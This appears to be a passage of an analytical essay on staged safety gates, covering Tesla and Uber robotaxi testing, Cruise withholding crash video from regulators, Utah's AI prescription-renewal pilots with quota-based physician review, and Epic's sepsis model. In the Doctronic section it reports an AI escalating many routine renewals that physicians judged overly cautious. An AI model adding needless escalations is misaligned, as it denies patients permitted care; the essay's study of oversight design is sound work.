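This is roughly what Tesla did. It kept monitors in all its cars for seven months and then let one car at a time drive without one. Its shareholder update for the second quarter of 2026, quoted by EVwire, lists testing, permits and training for emergency crews among the preparations for new cities. Elon Musk promised growth at a "hyper-exponential rate" in July 2025, but a year later the service had reached only a handful of other cities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).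 Tesla may have been careful, or the cars may not have been good enough, but either way its public targets did not set the pace.

The rule of three even supports fast growth when the possible events are minor. After n miles without an event, the worst plausible rate is 3/n, so another n miles should bring no more than about three events on average, whatever the size of n. A fleet can therefore keep doubling its total mileage without raising the worst plausible number of events in each new stage. At the worst plausible rate, Tesla's next 620,000 miles after July could have brought about five events. That would be tolerable if the events were bent bumpers but not if they were deaths, and the record in July was far too short to rule out a death rate much higher than that of human drivers.

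The calculation works only if the new miles resemble the old ones. James notes that Tesla has not published its mileage by city, so outsiders can't tell whether a million miles meant substantial driving in all six cities or mostly driving in Austin. Electrek reported that in June Houston had only three active cars and Dallas seven. Elluswamy nonetheless expects the time needed to launch in a new city to fall towards zero, until Tesla opens whole states at once. Tesla would then be launching in each new place based almost entirely on evidence from other places.

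The totals have also become harder to interpret. On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it was unclear whether these included supervised miles or testing before the service opened. The figure also combines miles driven by the Model Y and the Cybercab, a newer car without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla plans to launch the Cybercab in Miami on 10 December. To judge whether it is ready, a gate holder would need to know how many miles the Cybercab has driven unsupervised in Austin and Dallas, how many crashes it had in those miles, and how many crashes would make Tesla take it off the road.

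## All three pressures at once: Uber and Cruise

Uber and Cruise both stopped their self-driving cars only after one had killed or badly injured someone. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman about 20 feet in San Francisco. Uber had removed several of its own safeguards before the death. Cruise had its permits, but the state regulator that could suspend them did not get the full video of the collision for 11 days.

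### Uber's test cars in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit kept 40 test cars in Tempe. The software drove while a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The official account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, well away from a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It registered the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up at about the same time, and the car hit Herzberg at 39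 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, because an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to prevent the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

#### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried one person who watched the road from the driver's seat and another who noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles.

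Uber had moved to a stage with a weaker human check. In its account, the NTSB mentions no error rate or other criterion that the cars or operators had to meet first, so this looks like a bypass.

In *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Matousek reports that an Uber spokesperson defended the change by saying the second employee was there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. That may describe the job fairly, but a second person can also see the road, and few operators would watch television next to a colleague. After the change, the remaining operator also had to use the tablet, which gave her a reason to look away from the road.

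Removing one of a car's two operators can save money or time, depending on what the company does with the spare staff. Suppose a company has 100 operators, each car covers 100 miles a day, and the company wants a million test miles. Working in pairs, the operators cover 5,000 miles a day and need 200 days. Working alone, all 100 can finish in 100 days, or 50 can finish in 200. Uber's explanation suggests that it mostly chose speed. Its mileage is consistent with this, rising from a total of one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash.

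#### Emergency braking

The Volvo that hit Herzberg came with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other.

Uber's software could brake too, but in an emergency it waited one second first. The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her during that second. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

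Uber was worried about false alarms, a reasonable concern with immature software. Suppose the software raises 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency, and one sudden stop in 200 causes a rear-end collision. Hard braking would then cause five collisions for each emergency it handled. The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking could make technical sense. But the delay is safe only if the operator is paying attention.

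Hard braking would have helped even at the last moment. When the software registered that a collision was imminent, the car was roughly 70 feet away at 43 mph, on a road where it could brake at 0.92 g. If the brakes had taken a quarter of a second to act, it would have hit Herzberg at around 20 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up.

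Business Insider reported in November 2018 that several Uber engineers had emailed colleagues in November 2017 to say they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. The engineers argued that in a real emergency the operator would already have taken over, although Uber had just cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Suppose that when the software fails to brake for a pedestrian, the operator also misses her one time in ten, a second operator one time in five and Volvo's system one time in four. If these misses are independent, all three happen together one time in 200. With only the first operator left, the pedestrian is missed one time in ten, which is 20 times as often. A manager who approved each removal separately would have seen a smaller increase each time, much as Alaska Airlines did with its two maintenance intervals.

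#### Who was watching the operators?

Uber's unit had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that field. This meant that whoever ran the tests should also have been ready to stop them.

Every Uber car had an inward-facing camera for checking on its operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its written rules made using a phone while operating a car grounds for dismissal. Uber kept records only of the checks that found something, so nobody could tell whether the 18 cases came from 20 checks, which would be a crisis, or from 20,000, which might be tolerable.

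Even a very small sample of the operator's recordings could have exposed her inattention. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the trip looking at her phone. If a supervisor had checked ten random moments from a trip like that, the chance that her eyes were on the road in all ten would have been under 2%. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

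Matousek reports that some employees also warned managers, when the change was made, that a lone operator might lose concentration over long periods. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that five days before the crash, an operations manager named Robbie Miller emailed senior executives that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". He also wrote that operators rarely lost their jobs over repeated infractions. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Managers had little time to act on his email, but employees had raised the concern about lone operators about five months earlier.

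#### Evidence for the three pressures

Part of the evidence for schedule pressure at Uber comes from internal documents, which set a goal of winning approval to test a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018, according to New York Times reporting carried by ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. The same report put the self-driving unit's losses at $100 million to $200 million a quarter, while Uber was preparing to go public. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* recounts that Eric Meyhofer, who led the unit, framed the problem as whether Uber could build a self-driving car quickly and cheaply enough to fix its revenue problems.

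Business Insider describes a nearer deadline, a demonstration ride that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to take around April 2018. Employees said the unit's leaders feared he might close it. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. The engineers sent their email about emergency manoeuvres two days later. The timing suggests a connection, and gentler braking makes a ride smoother, but the engineers gave only a safety reason in the email.

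| Pressure | Evidence at Uber | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The unit was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter. | Report (ABC15) |
| Cost | Uber removed the second operator to save wages. | Inference |
| Schedule | Having one operator per car let Uber run more test cars. | Official finding, based on Uber's explanation |
| Schedule | Uber wanted approval for an Arizona service by the end of 2018. | Report, from internal documents |
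| Schedule | Engineers restricted braking to make the demonstration smoother. | Inference |
| Confidence | The operator's distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. | Official finding |
| Confidence | Uber removed the second operator because testing was going well. | One NTSB board member's view |

The last item comes from a separate statement by Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, and it conflicts with other evidence. In March 2018, Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Rose Law Group Reporter's *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*. Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. The comparison is rough because the two companies drove on different roads. Still, managers who saw these figures can't have thought that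 testing was going very well.

The operator had more reason to relax. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so the route may have been much easier than Uber's others. Confidence pressure therefore explains her behaviour better than it explains the company's decision. Even a manager who looked only at deaths would have had little basis for confidence, because by the rule of three, three million miles without a death is consistent with a death rate as high as about 90 times that of human drivers.

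In a safety report quoted by Business Insider, Uber later acknowledged that some of the ways it had tracked progress created "perverse incentives". If a unit judges its cars by how far they go without human help, operators may hesitate to take over, which makes the record look better than it should, much as the warehouse's inattentive supervisor did. Former employees also described bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received the bonuses and that it had ended them.

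#### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume until 20 December 2018. It then tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Each car carried two people again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the brakes act faster and changed the software to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had changed the frequency of its radars to stop the interference. Uber could probably have made this change before the crash, so the interference was a weak reason to test without Volvo's braking.

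This returned Uber to an earlier stage, with much narrower operating conditions. Uber also moved its operational safety team out of the operations department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It expected to need four or five years to build a full safety management system. The NTSB closed its recommendation on that system in April 2024, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page notes that another developer has acquired the unit.

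### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise had offered driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for some since June 2022. In August 2023, less than two months before the collision, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car had almost no time to brake and hit her at about 19 mph. It stopped, then drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

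The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error contributed to its pulling over. It could have driven up to 100 feet to find a place to stop, but it stopped after 20 because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the car's systems registered as a faulty speed sensor. These details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and its engineering appendix, which the tech writer Dan Luu has summarised at length.

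Cruise had driven more than five million miles before this without injuring a pedestrian. That record gives an upper bound of about one such injury per 1.7 million miles. But it could not show how the car would behave with an injured person underneath it, because that situation had presumably never come up.

#### What the regulators saw

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager told colleagues that the car had moved again after the collision. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company began briefing officials. Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to let them ask about it. The employee who played it was working from home with a bad internet connection.

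| Briefing on 3 October | What happened to the video | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser, 10:05 a.m. | Connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | It froze or went blank at key moments | No |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Connection problems, and the officials doubt they saw all of it | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | It played normally, several times | Yes, because the officials noticed and asked |

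The dragging came up only in the meeting where the video worked. Cruise's staff did not mention it in the others, and one employee later wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's written report of the same day left out the dragging. In a follow-up report on 11 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. Nobody had told the paralegal who prepared it to add anything. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, on 2 November, after GM had urged the company to be more thorough.

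The DMV asked for a more complete video on 10 October and received it three days later. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at the first meeting. The DMV had the power to suspend the permits all along, but it did not have the full video for the first 11 days after the collision because it depended on Cruise to supply it, and Cruise had good reason to fear the consequences of doing so.

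#### Who could have stopped the cars sooner?

Cruise's executives had the evidence on the first day. On the afternoon of 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked about grounding the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West refused. The cars carried passengers for another three weeks with a fault the company knew about.

If the fleet drove 300,000 miles in those three weeks, one such collision in five million miles suggests about a 6% chance of another. Vogt and West could have argued that this made a repeat very unlikely, but the estimate rests on a single event, and the chance could plausibly be as high as 25%. Those odds are uncomfortable when the likely result is a car dragging someone, especially as the first car might have dragged its victim five times as far as it did. Cruise might also have found a less drastic option than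 grounding every car, such as switching off the pullover after any collision until the fix was ready. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to update the software.

#### What Quinn Emanuel found

After the suspension, Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's main findings word for word. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. It described leaders as fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car, not the Nissan, for the accident. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

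Cruise's first press statement left out the dragging, which its writers did not yet know about. The next morning, senior leaders discussed correcting the statement but decided not to. For several days, the communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that Cruise at some point began misleading the public intentionally, and that the details in the Quinn report support this more strongly than its conclusions do.

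The report describes in detail how Cruise handled one collision after it happened, but it has serious limits as evidence about gates. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and interviewed no regulators. Smith notes that the report contains almost nothing about GM's role. It also leaves out the safety of Cruise's cars and the company's safety processes, so it can't establish whether Cruise expanded too soon.

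| Pressure | Evidence at Cruise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff abandoned the written plan for handling incidents as "too manually intensive". | Report (Quinn Emanuel) |
| Schedule | On 23 October, Cruise was still trying to find out why the DMV had been silent about expanding its fleet. | Report (Quinn Emanuel) |
| Schedule | Cruise expanded before it was ready because of a deadline. | Inference, with no direct evidence |
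| Confidence | Staff prepared to tell NHTSA that they had found no fault in the car's response. | Report (Quinn Emanuel) |
| Confidence | Leaders kept the cars running because the Nissan had caused the first impact. | Inference |

None of this is an official finding, and the evidence on cost and schedule is thin. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It moved the technical work to driver assistance for ordinary cars. This shows that cost mattered a great deal by then, but not that it shaped decisions in the summer of 2023.

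The best-documented pressure at Cruise was fear of bad publicity. One executive described the company as "under siege" on the night of the collision. That fear differs somewhat from cost, schedule or confidence pressure, though a damaged reputation would also have threatened the expansion. It led Cruise to keep evidence from the gate holder, which weakened the gate even though the permit rules did not change.

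### Was it just poor leadership?

Both investigations put much of the blame on how the two companies were managed. If that is the whole explanation, the pressures hardly mattered, and better managers would have prevented both failures.

Some of what went wrong at Uber looks more like poor management than a response to cost or schedule pressure. Uber's policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but the operator in Tempe never took one. Her supervisor arrived at the scene right after the crash and did not ask her to take one, though a test that night would have cost very little and delayed nothing. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know which features other teams had disabled, which is also more a management failure than a response to a deadline.

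But poor managers under no pressure would presumably make mistakes in both directions, sometimes keeping unnecessary checks. Uber's largest changes all reduced safeguards. Removing an operator gave it more miles, and restricting the brakes gave it fewer sudden stops. This is only weak evidence for pressure, since neglect also tends to save time and money.

After the crash, Uber put the second operator back and cut its cars' speed, even though most of the unit's leaders stayed and at least some of the deadline pressure remained. According to Business Insider, senior managers heard in September 2018 that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". But by the time testing resumed, someone had died, federal investigators had examined the company, and Uber had said it would not resume without authorisation from Pennsylvania. It had also hired an experienced head of safety. The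 effects of these changes can't be separated, but largely the same leaders accepted much stricter rules once outsiders were checking.

Leadership explains more at Cruise. Telling the DMV about the dragging would have taken one sentence, and no deadline prevented it. Vogt wanted to show officials only the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but two members of the government affairs team, Prashanthi Raman and Eric Danko, pushed for the most complete video available despite being under the same pressure. Even so, Raman then attended the briefing for the mayor's adviser and did not mention the dragging. The company was so eager to prove that its car was not to blame that even employees who favored fuller disclosure did not always follow through.

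Pressure gives people a reason to loosen a gate, and leadership affects whether anyone resists. Cruise lost its chief executive and at least ten others within about three months, and replacing leaders may help, but a gate that holds only under a good chief executive is not binding. Cruise's safety and engineering teams raised the right question within a day of the collision, but the answer depended on two executives who wanted the cars to keep running.

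## Clinical AI: stages that end on a count instead of a pass mark

Uber went from two operators per car to one, and the NTSB reported no standard that the cars had to meet first. A Utah agreement that lets an AI renew prescriptions looks much more careful but has the same gap. It requires doctors to check every renewal for the first 250 patients, but doesn't set how many mistakes would require them to keep checking after that.

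"Review the first 250 patients" is a quota, which the organisation meets by doing the reviews. Adding "and go on only if doctors find no more than two unsafe renewals" turns it into a criterion, because the AI can then fail. The table shows how often each rule would let an AI through, assuming the doctors catch every unsafe renewal.

| True rate of unsafe renewals | Chance of passing the quota | Chance of passing the criterion |
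|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 54% |
| 3 in 100 | 100% | 2% |

This criterion is still fairly lenient, since an AI that endangers one patient in 100 passes more than half the time. But it stops the worst system almost every time, whereas the quota doesn't stop any system.

A quota also makes the end of a stage easy to predict. A clinic with ten new patients a day will reach 250 in 25 working days, so it can promise investors a date and plan to pay for fewer doctors after that. If the doctors then find eight unsafe renewals, anyone who wants a delay has to explain why eight is too many when nobody had set a limit, and justify the extra wages. If the pass mark were at most two unsafe renewals, the person who wants to go ahead would have to make the argument instead. Hasty reviews also count towards a quota, so a doctor who spends 30 seconds on each patient finishes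 the stage sooner and probably finds fewer problems.

A quota stops a clinic from ending a stage after 20 cases that happened to go well, and an outsider can easily check it. It also helps when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what error rate is normal. The clinic can use the first 250 patients to estimate that rate, set a pass mark, and apply it to the next 250.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

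Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can try out an AI product. One of its first agreements in medicine was with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft".

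A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew only drugs on a list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

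| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Each phase has benchmarks, but none of the benchmarks has a pass mark. In phase one, Doctronic measures how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's system. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed.

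Most of these figures are also poor measures of safety. A high approval rate could mean that most requests are routine or that the AI is careless. Doctronic must separately report complaints and any harm it learns of, but the agreement does not state how much harm would prevent the next phase.

The monthly sample in phase three is small enough to miss dangerous errors if they are rare. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are dangerous, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.

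The agreement also has no rule for sending the AI back from phase two to phase one. A software change does not restart the count either, although Doctronic promises in its proposal to make regular updates and use clinical outcomes in training.

#### Who can amend or end it

The three phases are in Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement. The director of the AI office can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Changes to the agreement itself need both parties' signatures. The office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and an inadequate plan voids the agreement.

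These are strong powers, and the office can use them much faster than a regulator that has to hold a hearing. But with just a signature, the office could shorten phase one as easily as it could add a pass mark. The state's medical board has no vote on either change and is entitled only to the benchmark results.

The agreement also creates some schedule pressure. Its 12 months began when the last party signed, on 24 October 2025, but patients could not use the service until around the turn of the year. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Without it, each week spent in phase one reduced the time left to show that the AI could work on its own, which was Doctronic's aim.

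### What the state has promised since

In April 2026, the state described a stricter gate than the one in the agreement. In a letter to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" in phase one before starting phase two, and that the AI would have to be safe in both phases before moving to phase three.

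This improves on a count alone, and the office can enforce it by amending the proposal or cancelling the agreement. But the state did not define consistent safety. It also claimed authority to cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met", which is hard to apply when the benchmarks have no numbers.

The office's undated guide for applicants, *Regulatory Relief Process*, goes further. It says companies should publish a quarterly report with the current phase, the date of each move between phases and the benchmark results that triggered it. They should also compare reviewers' rate of disagreement with the AI to their rate of disagreement with each other. The comparison matters because 91% agreement with the AI is poor if doctors agree with each other 99% of the time and excellent if they agree 85% of the time.

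Publication would let outsiders see what the office had accepted. But once a company has moved to the next phase, it can describe any result as the trigger. Whether Doctronic entered phase two with 88% agreement or 93%, it could publish that figure as the trigger. Readers could tell whether the move had depended on the result only if the office had published the pass mark beforehand.

### Two accounts that conflict with the agreement

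Early press coverage described a much longer first phase than the signed text does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which cites Politico, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions "in each medication class". The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 checks. The signed text sets a single count of 250 patients across all drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) both describe it that way.

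The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. If 2% of patients take a blood thinner, the first 250 patients would include about five who do. If the AI mishandled one in ten blood thinner renewals, the doctors would have a 59% chance of seeing no such mistake in the whole phase. A separate count for each drug class would very likely reveal the problem.

Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for the 1,000 patients in phase two. In August 2026, however, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic would sample only 10% of cases in that phase. With one renewal per patient, the sample would cover about 100 patients. If the reviewers found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.3%.

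The simplest explanation is that someone confused phase two with phase three, where the sample is 5 to 10%. The state's April letter also describes clinician review soon after each prescription in phase two. But the director could have approved a smaller sample in writing since then, which would weaken the requirement unless new evidence supported the change. The signed text remains the better guide to what Doctronic has to do.

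### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

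A second physician then looked at these disputed cases and usually sided with the AI. Either the first or the second physician agreed with the AI in 97% of recommended renewals. Among the cases that the AI had passed on, physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
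| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

*Doc in a Box* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the review "very reasonable", and the results are encouraging. A request for more information is a much milder objection than a finding that the renewal would hurt someone. About three months into the pilot, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

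The 97% figure is biased upward, though, because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the rate of agreement. Suppose the second physician had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and wanted more information in 5% of them. Both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 86% of recommended renewals. If the pass mark were 95%, the AI would pass on the "either physician" measure and fail on the other two. Nobody has set the pass mark or said which measure counts, so a company in a hurry could choose the measure that suits it.

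Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, Fierce Healthcare notes. The company hopes to need these physicians less, and they may find it easier to agree with the AI than to delay a renewal. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. An outside reviewer could check a random sample without seeing the AI's recommendation first, which would also reduce automation bias.

The published accounts give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement at first review could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With 50 requests, the range would be about 78% to 97%.

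The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides give no figures or method. If the state measured agreement between doctors only on disputed cases, doctors would appear to agree far less than they do on ordinary renewals.

#### What happens if Doctronic reduces the caution

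Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could help patients, since 87 in every 1,000 requests went to a doctor who judged the review unnecessary. The AI office wrote that this caution was welcome in a new system and that the office was in no rush to reduce it.

Suppose the tuning turns half of the unnecessary escalations and a tenth of the appropriate ones into renewals. The AI would then approve about 78% of requests instead of 72%, an improvement on the approval benchmark. Agreement at first review would fall only from 91% to 89%, but the renewals that no physician supported would nearly double, from 22 to 41 per 1,000.

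#### Which phase is the pilot in?

In July 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the pilot was still in phase one, and no later phase is on public record. The pilot's original 12 months ended in late October, so it needed an extension to continue.

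The first phase may have lasted this long because the state is holding the gate, or simply because Doctronic has not reached 250 patients yet. A published patient count would settle this. If Doctronic had passed 250 and doctors were still checking every renewal, that would be good evidence that the promise of consistent safety is binding.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that each renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. They also wrote that the board had learned of the pilot only after it had started.

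The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was checking every renewal, and that the board was advisory. ABC News reported that Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking for himself, later summed up the message to the board as "And no, you don't have a say in it". It also reported that the pilot's overseers were five AI specialists, none of them doctors.

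The state had a good case for continuing phase one. While a doctor approves every renewal, the AI can do little harm on its own, and suspending the pilot would also stop the collection of evidence. But this argument applies only to phase one, and the board was mainly worried about renewals without a doctor. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence showed they were safe.

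The criticism led the AI office to tighten the terms halfway through the pilot, as a gate holder should. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician at about day 90. According to the office's later slides, one drug has been removed from the list and the rules on health records are stricter.

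The memorandum's reasoning on health records is less reassuring. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or have the patient speak to a clinician first. It instead recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to do this and record their reasons if they refuse. The office argued that many doctors and pharmacists already renew prescriptions without a full record, and that a strict rule would shut out patients who have no regular doctor. Those are fair points. But it also argued that the strict rule would add little safety because physicians review every renewal in phase one. That argument no longer applies once the review ends, yet the softer rule would stay in force.

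### Nolla Health's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, which again end on counts.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews existing prescriptions | Issues new acne prescriptions |
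| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5 to 10% each month | A weekly sample |
| Upper bound on the error rate after a first stage without errors | 1.2% | 3% |

Nolla's first stage is shorter than Doctronic's, even though a new prescription is a harder decision than a renewal because no doctor has yet examined the patient and chosen the drug. But Nolla's mistakes are likely to do much less harm, since its AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, while Doctronic's list includes drugs for heart failure and diabetes. A looser standard for acne cream is therefore reasonable, but the office could set it by permitting a higher error rate instead of requiring a smaller count, which only makes the error rate harder to measure.

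Two of Nolla's terms look better than Doctronic's. Its weekly sample can reveal a bad software update within days, while a monthly one may take several weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also starts the 12 months only when customers can use the service, so a slow launch does not shorten the time for testing.

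How Utah writes these stages will soon affect many more patients. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If the state reuses the counts without adding pass marks, each company behind those proposals will also know roughly when its first stage ends, regardless of how well its AI performs.

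### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a leading American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it when there was little independent evidence of its accuracy. The number of hospitals using the model can reassure the next buyer, but that count doesn't measure how many sepsis cases the model finds.

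Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or two in three. Patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time were the ones an alert could have helped most, and the model flagged just 183 of them.

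The researchers also found that when they compared a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76 to 83%.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert level changes how many cases a hospital catches and how many false alarms it gets, but the 63% does not depend on that level, so tuning it could not have closed the gap with Epic's own figures. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

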